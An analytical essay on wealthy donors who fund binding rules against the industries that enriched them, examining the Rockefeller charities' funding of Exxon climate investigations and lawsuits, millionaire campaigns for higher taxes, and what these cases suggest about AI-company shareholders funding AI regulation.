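# Wealthy Donors Who Fund Regulation of the Industry That Made Them Rich

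## What it means to fund rules against one's own industry

Wealthy people, families and foundations sometimes pay for laws, lawsuits or campaigns that would restrict the industry their money came from. One well-documented example comes from the oil industry. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil, and ExxonMobil is its largest direct descendant. In 2015 reporters from Columbia University's journalism school published evidence that Exxon had accepted the science of climate change long before it began its campaign to cast doubt on that science. Family members still lead the board of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had helped to pay the reporters. Two of the fund's leaders, David Kaiser and Lee Wasserman, wrote in The New York Review of Books in December 2016 that they had hoped the findings would build support for strong climate policy. An Exxon spokesman accused the Rockefellers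 of funding "a conspiracy against us".

People with a fortune in an industry more often pay to oppose rules on it than to support them, so the exceptions need explaining. The exceptions also bear on whether people who own shares in AI companies will pay for laws that bind those companies. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees now hold large amounts of lab equity, meaning shares or share options in a company that builds the most advanced AI models. An online commenter quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

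### Who counts as an own-industry donor

An own-industry donor is a person, family or foundation that funds rules restricting the industry its fortune came from. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the fortune come from the industry that the rule would restrict? Inherited money counts.
2. How much exposure did the donor have? Exposure is how much of the donor's wealth would lose value if the rule passed, at the time of the gift. Someone who sold the last shares a year earlier has none.
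3. Does the money seek a binding rule, that is, a law, court order or tax that a company or person must obey under penalty? A voluntary commitment, which a company can drop, does not count.
4. Would this particular rule hurt the donor's own holdings, or mainly the donor's competitors?

A donor fits the definition only if their wealth came from the industry and they fund binding rules on it. How strongly the case shows that people will act against their financial interest depends on how much the donor still has invested in the industry and how the rules would affect those holdings.

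The Rockefeller Family Fund clearly meets the test of origin. It meets the test of a binding rule indirectly, since it paid for journalism; Wasserman told Fortune (2016) that the aim was "better public understanding and better climate policy". Many gifts similarly pay for research, reporting or organizing, and any resulting law may come years later or never. Such a gift counts when the donor has said that the goal is a law, court order or tax.

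Several other actions by rich critics of an industry fall outside the definition. Divestment means selling the shares of a company or industry, usually as a public statement. The shares pass to another owner, and the company stays under the same laws. Divestment also lowers the seller's exposure to the industry, so the timing of a sale matters. The Family Fund announced its sale of fossil-fuel holdings in March 2016, some months after the reporters had published. Shareholder resolutions also fall outside the definition. Members of the Rockefeller family met ExxonMobil's executives repeatedly over more than ten years and then put resolutions to its annual meetings, but the company defeated all of them. Had the resolutions passed, they would have changed the conduct of only one oil company.

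Even very large charitable gifts can have no effect on regulation. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares, but the company's stock-market filing describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable", and they have not decided who will receive the money. All of it could go to food banks and malaria charities, which would not lead to new rules for AI companies.

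A company's own political spending needs separate treatment too. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Shareholders bear that cost in proportion to their holdings, so an owner of 1.4% of the company bore about $560,000 of it. But the money left the company's account and no individual's, and a company can have commercial reasons for wanting a rule. The personal gift of $1 million that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported is closer to the behavior in question. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors.)

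Rich people who campaign for higher taxes on the rich are a related case. A tax is a binding rule, and these donors would pay it themselves, but it applies to rich people from every industry, so donors can support it without opposing their own. The cost is also certain once the tax passes. A person with $100 million who faces a yearly tax of 1% on all of it owes $1 million a year, while nobody knows beforehand how a safety law will affect a share price. The donor also cannot avoid a tax on total wealth by moving from one company's shares into another's. These campaigns are therefore good evidence about whether rich people will accept a personal loss, but weaker evidence about whether they will oppose the business that made them rich.

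### What a gift costs through the donor's own portfolio

Besides the money given, an own-industry donor loses something in expectation on the shares:

*cost = stake × fall in value if the rule passes × change in the chance of passing caused by the gift*

Suppose a rule would cut an AI company's value by 10%, and a gift raises the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point.

| Donor's stake | Loss if the rule passes | Expected cost of the gift |
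|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| $14 billion | $1.4 billion | $14 million |

The largest stakes are those of Anthropic's co-founders. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculates that each owned about 240 million shares, worth about $14 billion at the price of the last private funding round. At the public offer price of $83, each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and the gift cost about $20 million.

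All three donors lose one thousandth of their stake. They differ in how that loss compares with the size of the gift, which depends on how much it costs to change a law's chance of passing by a percentage point. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, provides a rough check. Kang tracked 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–2008 and modeled lobbying as a contest in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable-energy coalitions each choose how much to spend. A single coalition would have to spend $3 million or more to shift a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 points, even if nobody else lobbied. The average shift from all lobbying together was 0.05 points.

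By Kang's estimate, raising the rule's chances by one percentage point costs at least $2.5 million, which few people with a $5 million stake will spend. A more likely gift of $50,000 would raise the chances by about 0.02 points and reduce the expected value of that donor's stake by about $100. Per dollar given, the expected loss is a fifth of a cent on a $5 million stake, 4 cents on $100 million, and $5.60 on $14 billion. The founder could instead give the dollar to the rule's opponents and gain $5.60 in expectation. Self-interest therefore gives a founder a strong reason to oppose the rule, but a small holder almost none. Consistent with this, Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political giving followed Anthropic's side rather than their boss's.

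These figures assume that money affects AI politics as it affects energy lobbying, but a campaign donation may work quite differently from a lobbyist's fee. Still, evidence from a much bigger fight suggests that one point is a generous assumption for a single donor. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which failed in the Senate, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that this lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 points. Because the two sides' efforts partly offset each other, dividing the dollars by the points would not give the cost of moving the odds by one point.

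emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* shows how to estimate the fall in a company's value from a new rule. It combines the share prices of companies that lobbied on a climate bill with prices from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law, to infer what each company stood to gain or lose. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, which is discouraging for anyone who pays to get a rule passed.

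The formula leaves out much of what might hold a donor back. The employee's $50,000 gift costs them $100 through their portfolio, but if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, it costs all shareholders together about $30 million in expectation. Some of those shareholders are the employee's coworkers. Their anger, a lost promotion or a lost job could easily outweigh the $100, as could the discomfort of campaigning against work the employee has spent years on and is proud of.

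The rule may also bring gains. If a disaster would make the company worthless and a safety rule lowers its chance by one percentage point, the rule restores 1% of the stake, compared with the 10% it takes away. A donor who thinks the disaster could kill people will value preventing it at far more than that. A founder who pledges to give away 80% and does so would personally bear only $2.8 million of the $14 million loss, and charities would bear the rest. Whether that makes the founder freer to support the rule depends on how much the founder cares about what those charities would have done with the money.

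### Four explanations to test against each case

The simplest explanation is that the donor thinks the rule is right and accepts the cost. Research on ordinary political giving makes this less odd. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, pointed out that if contributions were investments, the returns would be absurdly high. By one estimate they cite, $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 preserved subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies did not have a political committee. The three concluded that giving is mainly a form of consumption, something people spend money on because they value taking part. Most of their evidence, however, concerns small sums. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections, and someone deciding whether to give $20 million may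 well consider the financial return more carefully. Conviction is the most convincing explanation when the donor was still heavily invested in the industry and backed a rule that would clearly hurt those investments.

Some donors may have little or no money left in the industry because they or their grandparents sold the company, and the proceeds are now in a broad mix of investments. Regulation would then cost them almost nothing. Such donors may be sincere, but their gifts are poor evidence of what people do while they still own the shares. The dates of the sale and the gift usually show whether a donor still owned shares when they gave.

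A donor may also profit from the rule. Economists call this raising rivals' costs: backing a rule because it hurts competitors more than oneself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, set out the logic for a market with one dominant company and many small ones. A compulsory product standard, for instance, may cost the leader almost nothing and drive small competitors out. If the standard raises the small companies' cost of making one more unit by *m*, and the leader keeps its output unchanged, the market price rises by

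*m* ÷ [1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)]

Here *s* is the leader's market share, *e* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *f* is the percentage by which the small companies expand their output at that higher price. If *s* is 0.5, *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 1, the price rises by half of *m*. A standard that adds $10 to the small companies' costs then raises the price by $5, and the leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than $5. For an owner of the leading company, the "fall in value" is then a rise, and the gift may pay for itself. This can't be ruled out without checking which companies the rule would burden and how heavily.

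Reputation is the hardest explanation to establish. A gift against one's own industry may win admiration or soften criticism of how the family got rich. The journalist Reeves Wiedeman, speaking of the Rockefellers in WNYC's *The Family that Made Exxon Is Now a Thorn in Its Side*, found it hard to imagine that they did not see "a little bit of kind of atoning for things". Atonement can be a matter of private conscience, which makes it a kind of conviction, or it can be a public performance. Publicity alone is not enough to distinguish the two, because a campaign for a law often needs a famous name. Donors are more likely to be acting from conscience if they kept giving after the gift brought lawsuits and hostile press, or if they gave secretly.

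More than one of the explanations can apply to the same person, and they affect how far any case can serve as a precedent. A base rate is the share of a defined group, called the reference class, that does something, and it serves as a first estimate for a new member of that group. A list of famous donors gives no base rate because it omits everyone with a similar fortune who gave nothing. The choice of reference class matters as much as the count. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and restrictions on the co-founders' shares can last up to a year from the November 2026 offering. Heirs and former owners who funded rules after selling are a reasonable guide to what those employees might do once they have sold, but a much poorer guide to what a founder who still holds 240 million shares might do.

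## The Rockefeller charities and the oil industry

Three large charities carry the Rockefeller name, and two of them have campaigned against the oil industry. The third and largest is the Rockefeller Foundation, which John D. Rockefeller set up in 1913 and whose board is independent of the family. It had no visible role in the dispute with Exxon, and it did not announce until December 2020 that it would sell its fossil-fuel holdings.

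The other two charities are smaller and closer to the family. Rockefeller's grandsons created the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 1940, which had about $860 million by 2014. Heirs started the Rockefeller Family Fund in 1967, which had $130 million in 2016, according to Institutional Investor. Family members led both boards in 2016, but Kaiser and Wasserman stressed in The New York Review of Books that the two funds are "independent, distinct institutions". Wasserman, who directed the Family Fund, is not a Rockefeller.

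### Private talks and the first sale

The dispute began when members of the family met privately with Exxon's executives and asked them to take climate change seriously. One of them was Neva Rockefeller Goodwin, an economist and a great-granddaughter of John D. Rockefeller. *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family* (Joselow, 2021) reports that Goodwin came to doubt Exxon's good faith because the family was mostly meeting the company's public-relations staff.

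Goodwin remembers one success. From 1989 to 2004, Exxon ran paid columns in The New York Times every Thursday. Goodwin told the company that one about its commitment to fighting global warming made it look silly. The column never appeared again, though her account is the only source linking this to her criticism.

In 2006 Senator Jay Rockefeller and a Republican colleague wrote to Exxon's new chief executive, Rex Tillerson, asking the company to stop paying groups that denied climate change. Two years later Goodwin co-sponsored a shareholder resolution that would have made Exxon study the risks it faced from climate change. It failed, like the family's other resolutions.

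On September 22, 2014, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund announced that it would divest from fossil fuels, starting with coal and tar sands. It promised to cut those two to less than 1% of its portfolio by the end of the year. Fossil fuels had made up 6.6% of the portfolio that April, or about $57 million.

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund sold its fossil fuel holdings partly for financial reasons. Its *10th Anniversary of the RBF's Divestment from Fossil Fuels* (2024) describes a "moral tension" between paying for climate work and owning oil companies. But it also cites an analysis by the research group Carbon Tracker, which found that the companies were overvalued because their books included reserves they would never be able to burn. An investor who believes that expects to do better by selling. However, Mission Investors Exchange's *A Five-Year Case Study of Fossil Fuel Divestment* records that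 the fund had to overcome resistance from its own investment committee.

### The 2015 grants and what followed

In 2015 the Brothers Fund gave $200,000 to InsideClimate News, a non-profit news website, and the Family Fund gave $200,000 to Columbia's journalism school. The website began publishing its findings about Exxon that September, and Columbia's reporters published theirs in the Los Angeles Times in October. Both teams showed that Exxon's managers had known far more than the company told the public. In 1977, for instance, an Exxon scientist told the company's Management Committee that scientific opinion overwhelmingly blamed fossil fuels for the rise in carbon dioxide. In 1988 an Exxon public affairs manager proposed in a draft memo that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

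Sources disagree about how much the funders knew beforehand. Joselow writes that both grants paid for the investigations. Kaiser and Wasserman agree about the Columbia investigation, which the Family Fund had commissioned. They say the Family Fund had also made grants to InsideClimate News, but "we didn't know they were engaged in this project". In a statement published by Fortune, Exxon's spokesman held the Family Fund responsible for both sets of articles.

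These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kaiser and Wasserman wrote only on behalf of the Family Fund, so their denial does not cover the Brothers Fund, which was one of the website's largest supporters. A general grant to a news organization can also pay for an investigation the donor has never heard of. The terms of the Brothers Fund's grant would help settle the matter, but neither account includes them.

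There is a smaller discrepancy in Wasserman's accounts of the Columbia project. He told reporters in March 2016 that "no specific company was targeted". In an essay later that year, he and Kaiser described an inquiry into Exxon and other US oil companies, and explained that it looked promising because Exxon in particular had led the denial of climate science. The inquiry was open to other companies, but Exxon was clearly the main focus.

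The articles gave government lawyers grounds for two kinds of case. The first was investor fraud. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead shareholders about serious risks to its business, so Exxon might have committed fraud if it understood those risks and kept quiet. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an investigation on that theory in 2015. Massachusetts, California and the US Virgin Islands followed, and 13 more attorneys general said they were considering it. In August 2016 the federal Securities and Exchange Commission began to examine how Exxon valued its assets.

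In the second kind of case, cities, counties and states argued that oil companies had misled the public about the harm from their products and should help pay for damage from the resulting floods and wildfires. By May 2021 five states and more than a dozen local governments had sued.

Exxon's lawyers also gave the articles a central role, arguing in court that the attorneys general had used this "so-called journalism" as a pretext for their investigations. Both sides therefore treat the reporting as a cause of the investigations but disagree about whether it justified them. It is less clear how much the Family Fund's $200,000 contributed. InsideClimate News published first and had most of the story, so some of the investigations would probably have begun without Columbia's work.

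The fraud investigations did Exxon little harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed its inquiry in 2018 without taking action, and Exxon won New York's case at trial in 2019. The suits over climate damage have lasted longer.

### What the donors stood to lose

The Family Fund announced its own divestment in March 2016. In a statement that Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reprinted, it told advisers to sell directly held shares in ExxonMobil, coal and tar sands at once, but said that holdings in funds run by other managers would take longer. It said that keeping fossil-fuel investments made little sense "financially or ethically", so, like the Brothers Fund, it did not present the sale as a sacrifice. "It's a statement more than anything," Wasserman told Institutional Investor.

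The Family Fund, unlike the Brothers Fund, paid for the reporting before it announced that it would sell its fossil fuel holdings, so it still held them when it made the grant. They made up only 6% of its $130 million endowment, or $7.8 million, and Exxon was just part of that. If the Columbia grant had raised the chance of a climate law by one percentage point, and the law would have cut the value of these holdings by 10%, the fund's expected loss would have been $7,800, on a grant of $200,000. That loss would have come from the charity's endowment rather than from any heir's own money.

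The fortune's age explains much of this. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the US government broke it into 34 companies in 1911. His descendants had more than a century to move the money into other investments before they funded investigations of Exxon.

The Brothers Fund may even have stood to gain from climate laws. It had decided to put up to 10% of its assets, or as much as $86 million, into clean energy and other businesses focused on climate change. That upper limit was more than the fund had held in fossil fuels, and a law that hurt oil companies could well have helped some of those businesses. Nothing suggests that the fund made its grants for this reason, but the grants are poor evidence that donors will pay for rules that cost them money.

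Selling its fossil fuel investments did not visibly hurt the Brothers Fund either. Cooper (2020) reports that the fund earned 7.76% a year in the five years to the end of 2019, compared with 6.71% for an index of 70% stocks and 30% bonds that included fossil fuels. The fund had only 6.6% of its money in fossil fuels, so divestment could explain the whole gap only if the investments it sold did worse than their replacements by about 16 percentage points a year. Oil shares did badly in those years, but the fund's other investment choices probably mattered too.

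CIO's *Review Finds Impact Investing, Fossil Fuel Divestment Do Not Harm Returns* reports that the fund returned 7.76% a year over the ten years to December 2024, more than one percentage point above its main benchmark. Both the return and the margin match the five-year results, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone may have carried over the five-year figures by mistake, so the five-year comparison is safer to use.

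The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's endowment grew from $858 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2024. A $250 million bequest from David Rockefeller accounts for more than half of the increase. The rest came even though the fund doubled its regular grants and made about $100 million in special withdrawals. By March 2026, only 0.1% of the portfolio was still in fossil fuels, according to the fund's *Fossil Fuel Divestment*.

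Goodwin gave up a larger share of what she held. In 2016 she sold her Exxon shares and donated the $400,000 in proceeds, twice what the Family Fund had paid Columbia, to the fund's environmental program. She told Joselow that she was "really disgusted with the lying that the company had been doing". Giving away the whole value of a holding costs a donor far more than a climate law would have. But the sale also left Goodwin with no Exxon shares to worry about, and $400,000 is a modest sum in a family worth billions.

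### Which grants sought binding rules

After 2015, more of the charities' money went to groups that wanted courts to make oil companies pay damages, which count as a binding rule because a court orders them. Anna Massoglia of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, calculated for Joselow's article that Rockefeller charities gave more than $3 million from 2015 to 2019 to organizations that supported the climate lawsuits.

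Much of this money also paid for other work. The largest grantee that Joselow names is 350.org, an environmental group that campaigns against pipelines and for divestment, as well as for holding oil companies to account. Two other grantees were more directly involved in the lawsuits. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development housed the Center for Climate Integrity, which promotes the lawsuits to the public and to local officials. EarthRights International, a legal non-profit, helped the city of Boulder, Boulder County and San Miguel County in Colorado sue Exxon and another oil company, Suncor, in 2018.

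| Step | Money | Did it seek a binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and shareholder resolutions | No grants | No |
| Divestment in 2014 and 2016 | About $64 million of holdings | No |
| Grants to the two groups of journalists, 2015 | $400,000 | Indirectly, in the Family Fund's case |
| 350.org, 2015–2019 | More than $1 million | In part |
| Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, 2015–2019 | $775,000 | Yes, for the part that promoted lawsuits |
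| EarthRights International, 2015–2019 | $175,000 | Yes, for the part that went to lawsuits |

The two groups most closely involved in the lawsuits received at most $950,000 from these grants over five years, or about a tenth of 1% of the two charities' combined endowments.

Opponents give higher figures. *Foreign Funded NGO at Center of Anti-Fossil Fuel Activism*, an unsigned exhibit from a hearing of the US House of Representatives, puts the institute's income from "the Rockefellers" at over $1 million in 2017 alone, while Massoglia's total is $775,000 over five years. The exhibit's figure may be higher because it also counts Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a separate organization that handles giving for many outside donors. The exhibit also reports that the foundation of Christopher Hohn, a British hedge-fund billionaire, gave the Center for Climate Integrity at least $7 million in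 January 2018, so even by the exhibit's figures the Rockefellers were a minor funder of the center.

The charities' support for research may have had more influence than its cost suggests. The Family Fund helped pay for a 2017 study in which Harvard researchers Naomi Oreskes and Geoffrey Supran examined the newspaper columns that Goodwin had complained about. The study concluded that the columns had misled the public. Delaware and Minnesota later cited the columns in their suits as examples of deceptive messages to consumers.

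In 2020 two heirs, Rebecca Rockefeller Lambert and Peter Gill Case, went further with their own money. They started the Equation Campaign, which supports people trying to stop new oil and gas projects, and pledged about $30 million over ten years. That is roughly $3 million a year, about as much as the charities gave over five years to groups backing the climate lawsuits. The campaign's first director, Katie Redford, had co-founded EarthRights International.

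The Equation Campaign only partly seeks binding rules. Some of its grants help communities challenge permits. A refused permit or a court order binds the company that wanted to build, but it usually stops only one pipeline or terminal and leaves the laws for the rest of the industry unchanged. Other grants pay for protests and protesters' legal defense. Lambert and Case have not made the amount of oil stock they owned at the time of their pledge a public part of the campaign, though it would matter a great deal here.

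### The lawsuits and climate-cost laws in late 2026

Boulder's suit has become the most important climate case in the country, eight years after EarthRights helped to file it. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026 about whether the suit can go ahead. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims. Kusnetz writes for Inside Climate News, which the Brothers Fund supported in 2015. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration urged the court to end the suit.

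The outcome was still unclear after the arguments. Only eight justices took part, because Samuel Alito had withdrawn from the case. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, found them divided over how to decide it. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes them as reluctant to agree that the Constitution forbids such suits, but doubtful that the suits can succeed. A win for Boulder would only allow its suit to continue toward a trial. A tie would do the same, because Colorado's highest court had allowed the suit, but would set no precedent for other states. The court had not ruled by early December.

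States have also tried to make oil companies pay through legislation. New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, applies to companies responsible for more than one billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024. State regulators would divide a $75 billion charge among them to fund protection against floods, heat and storms. A company would owe its share whether or not it had broken any law at the time. Massoglia's total covers grants only up to 2019, so it does not show how much the charities spent on the campaign for this law.

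Two federal judges have now blocked New York's climate superfund law. Judge Brenda Sannes ruled against it on August 31, 2026, in a case that 22 states and several business groups had brought. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) explains the reasoning. In 2021 a federal appeals court had rejected New York City's own damages suit against oil companies because making companies pay for emissions is a way of regulating those emissions. The federal Clean Air Act already gives that job to the national government. Sannes saw "very little daylight" between the city's suit and the state's law. She also held that a state cannot interfere in foreign affairs by charging companies for a global problem.

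On September 23, Judge Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion in a suit by the federal government. He permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, according to Jones (2026) in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*. The state had been due to bill companies by June 2028. Vermont passed a similar law in 2024, which the Justice Department has challenged on the same grounds. Brown (2026) writes in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* that the first New York ruling could make Connecticut and other states hesitate.

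An appeal could still revive New York's law, and the Supreme Court's ruling in the Boulder case may matter more than either judge's decision. In Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights*, experts said the Court's view of climate lawsuits could overshadow the first New York ruling. Congress could also intervene. Three weeks before the Boulder hearing, Republican members introduced bills to protect fossil-fuel companies from such claims.

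The money has so far led to a public record of what Exxon knew, several investigations and many lawsuits, but not yet to a binding rule that clearly survives in court. That is a weak result for campaigners, though it cost the Rockefeller charities fairly little because they paid only a small part of the total.

### Exxon's charge of conspiracy

Exxon objected both to the articles and to the people who paid for them. It said the reporters had wrongly suggested that the company reached "definitive conclusions" decades before the world's experts. It also pointed to its scientists' peer-reviewed papers on climate change, nearly 50 of them by a single scientist, as evidence that it had not kept its research secret. Kaiser and Wasserman answered that almost no member of the public read those papers, while a great many people saw the company's columns in The New York Times.

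Exxon's best evidence about the funders is a January 2016 meeting at the Family Fund's office. Justin Anderson, a lawyer for Exxon, told a Massachusetts judge that the participants had discussed creating scandal and weakening the company's political standing. Wasserman acknowledged that the fund had hosted the meeting and said its purpose was to hear how leading advocates thought they should respond to Exxon's conduct. The meeting shows that the groups coordinated their campaign, but not that they planned the reporting or New York's investigation together, since both had begun the year before.

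Exxon sued the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts to stop their investigations. New York Magazine's *The Rockefellers vs. the Company That Made Them Rockefellers* describes a November 2017 hearing at which the company argued that the family was funding a conspiracy against it. Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed the suit in March 2018, finding it implausible that the attorneys general had acted in bad faith.

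The Family Fund replied that it had done what citizens' groups normally do. A reporter who covered the dispute told WVXU (2016) that the fund regarded its grants as civic engagement. Wasserman later told Joselow that in America it is "considered noble when citizen organizations band together". Marco Simons, an EarthRights lawyer representing the Colorado governments, said that funders had no say in how the organization ran its cases.

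The two sides agree on most of the facts about the money but disagree about its scale. William Allison, a consultant whose firm works for Exxon, claimed that the family had spent "tens of millions of dollars" over nearly a decade. His total covers activists, academics, journalists and lawyers, so it may not contradict the narrower figure of $3 million. He also argued that the lawsuits would do nothing about climate change. This criticism is serious because a damages award pays for past harm and reduces emissions only if the threat of more awards changes what companies do.

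The dispute put the charities under some pressure. Bloggers called for the government to prosecute "the Rockefellers" under a law meant for organized crime. In 2016 Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the House science committee, demanded the correspondence of both funds and six other groups about the investigations. All eight groups refused twice, and Smith then issued subpoenas. The charities carried on, and in 2022 the Brothers Fund added $100 million in climate grants over ten years, some of it to challenge the financing of fossil fuels. If either charity had mainly wanted to improve the family's reputation, it could have chosen less contentious causes.

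### How many of the heirs took part

Forbes counted more than 70 Rockefeller heirs with a combined $8.4 billion, according to Joselow. Kaiser and Wasserman count over 270 living family members because they include spouses and stepchildren. Support was broadest for the mildest step, the shareholder resolutions, which a majority of the adults backed. The resolutions cost them nothing, and their main request was that Exxon admit and study a risk.

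The boards of the two charities chose to pay the reporters and the groups behind the lawsuits. Most heirs had no vote, so the grants are weak evidence of what a typical Rockefeller would do with personal money. Three of the more than 70 heirs, or about 4%, are known to have given their own money: Goodwin, Lambert and Case. Others may have given privately, so the true share could be higher.

If only a majority supported the resolutions, some relatives probably disapproved, though others may have declined to sign without being opposed. Kaiser and Wasserman name no objector but write that the family has "different political perspectives" and that its members "rarely do anything unanimously". The relatives who did act had different reasons. New York Magazine connects younger Rockefellers' concern with the rising sea at the family's island estate in Maine, and with the knowledge that their own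 good fortune had helped to cause it. Goodwin objected to what the company's managers did after they understood the science, but she did not think her great-grandfather had been wrong to found it.

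## Millionaires who campaign for higher taxes on the rich

Some Rockefellers have also backed a tax on their own inheritances. In February 2001 Steven C. Rockefeller and David Rockefeller Jr. signed a full-page advertisement in The New York Times against repealing the estate tax, the US federal tax on large fortunes when their owners die. All the signers had paid the tax or expected to owe it, according to CBS News' *Tax Us, Please!* (2001). Other groups of rich people have since asked for higher taxes on themselves. But far fewer people have paid for the lobbying and advertising that might turn the request into law than have signed letters, which costs nothing.

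### The estate tax petition of 2001

Responsible Wealth, a project of the Boston group United for a Fair Economy, organized a petition against President George W. Bush's proposal to phase out the estate tax by 2009. Chuck Collins, a great-grandson of the meatpacker Oscar Mayer, had co-founded Responsible Wealth. The petition's best-known advocate was William Gates Sr., a Seattle lawyer and the father of Microsoft's Bill Gates. At the time, an estate owed nothing on its first $675,000 and between 37% and 55% on the rest. AP's *Wealthy Americans Join Tax Fight* (2001) reports that only 2% of Americans who died each year left enough to owe the tax.

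About 120 people signed the petition at first, and more than 1,100 had done so by 2002. The investor George Soros and the media owner Ted Turner drew most of the attention, but Gates (2001) told senators in *Preserving and Protecting Family Business Legacies* that most signers had between $1 million and $10 million. He argued that private fortunes owe much to public schooling and order, and that poorer taxpayers would have to make up the lost revenue.

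Some of the less famous signers had more to lose in proportion to their wealth. The estate tax exempts money left to charity, so a billionaire who plans to give nearly everything away would owe little. A business owner who wanted to leave $5 million to their children would have owed roughly $2 million.

Gates and Collins wrote in The American Prospect in 2002 that the campaign for repeal had spent millions of dollars over more than a decade, and that its backers included heirs to the Gallo wine and Mars candy fortunes.

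The 2001 tax law reduced the estate tax in stages and abolished it for 2010, but the law was then due to expire and the old rules to return. Attempts to make the repeal permanent failed in the Senate in 2002 and 2006. The Nation's *Responsible Wealth Trumps Irresponsible Estate Tax Repeal* gives much of the credit to rich opponents of repeal, because members of Congress listen to rich people. The cost of repeal, which Gates and Collins put at $800 billion between 2011 and 2021, probably mattered too.

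The estate tax survived, but in a much weaker form. In 2009 Gates supported a bill that would have raised $31 billion more over ten years than the House version, according to Common Dreams (2009). Gates's bill did not become law. Since January 2026 each person has been able to leave $15 million free of the tax. That is 22 times the 2001 amount, while consumer prices have less than doubled. The top rate is now 40%.

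### Patriotic Millionaires: members and money

Patriotic Millionaires is the largest American group of this kind with a permanent staff. It began in 2010 with a letter asking President Obama to let the Bush tax cuts expire for people with incomes over $1 million. InfluenceWatch, a critical website that profiles advocacy groups, counts 42 original signers and credits the Democratic strategist Erica Payne with recruiting them. A later organization that Collins co-founded merged into the group in 2015.

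Members of Patriotic Millionaires need an income of at least $1 million a year or assets of at least $5 million, which may include money in a family foundation. The group had about 200 members in 2026, and they can keep their names private. Its 2025 member guide sets the minimum contribution at $10,000 a year and the highest tier at $100,000. *Wealth for the Common Good*, an older brochure from the group, asked for $2,500.

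The money goes to a research charity and a 501(c)(4) group, which is a US non-profit that may lobby and do some election work without naming its donors. Cause IQ's *Patriotic Millionaires Research Center* shows that the charity raised $3.9 million in 2023, spent $4.8 million and had 18 employees. The lobbying group raised $890,000 that year, down from $1.1 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Patriotic Millionaires*.

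Together the two raised about $4.8 million in 2023, or about $24,000 for each of 200 members. About four-fifths went to the charity. Donors can deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income, so some members reduced their own taxes by funding a campaign for higher ones. The charity also used part of its budget to help fund a lawsuit that had little to do with taxes, brought against Donald Trump and his company over their promotion of business opportunities to consumers.

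The group describes itself as "100% member funded", which is close to the truth but hard to confirm. The charity's largest listed grants came from Fidelity's charitable fund ($325,452), the Chicago Community Trust ($200,000) and the Amalgamated Charitable Foundation ($145,000). Rich people often give through such intermediaries, so this may well be members' money. The lobbying group also received two small grants that look like outside money: $50,000 in 2022 from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which finances many progressive campaigns, and $25,000 in 2020 from the Atlantic Advocacy Fund.

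These sums are tiny compared with what rich people spend on politics in general. Fortune (2026) reports that the 100 biggest-giving billionaire families gave about $1.84 billion to committees backing Republicans in 2024, nearly 400 times what Patriotic Millionaires raised the year before. Not all of that money was meant to influence tax policy, but Republicans have generally opposed raising taxes. George Soros and his son Alex have put about $102.8 million into the 2026 elections. Both have signed a letter asking for a wealth tax, but their election money supports Democrats generally, so it should not count as spending on that tax.

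### How the group campaigns

Patriotic Millionaires relies mainly on the surprise of hearing rich people ask for higher taxes. Its staff train members to give interviews, write articles and testify to legislators. The group also tries to pair every Democratic office in Congress with at least one of its members, who calls the office when the group wants a vote or a co-sponsor. U.S. Senate records from 2026 list a registered lobbyist for the group.

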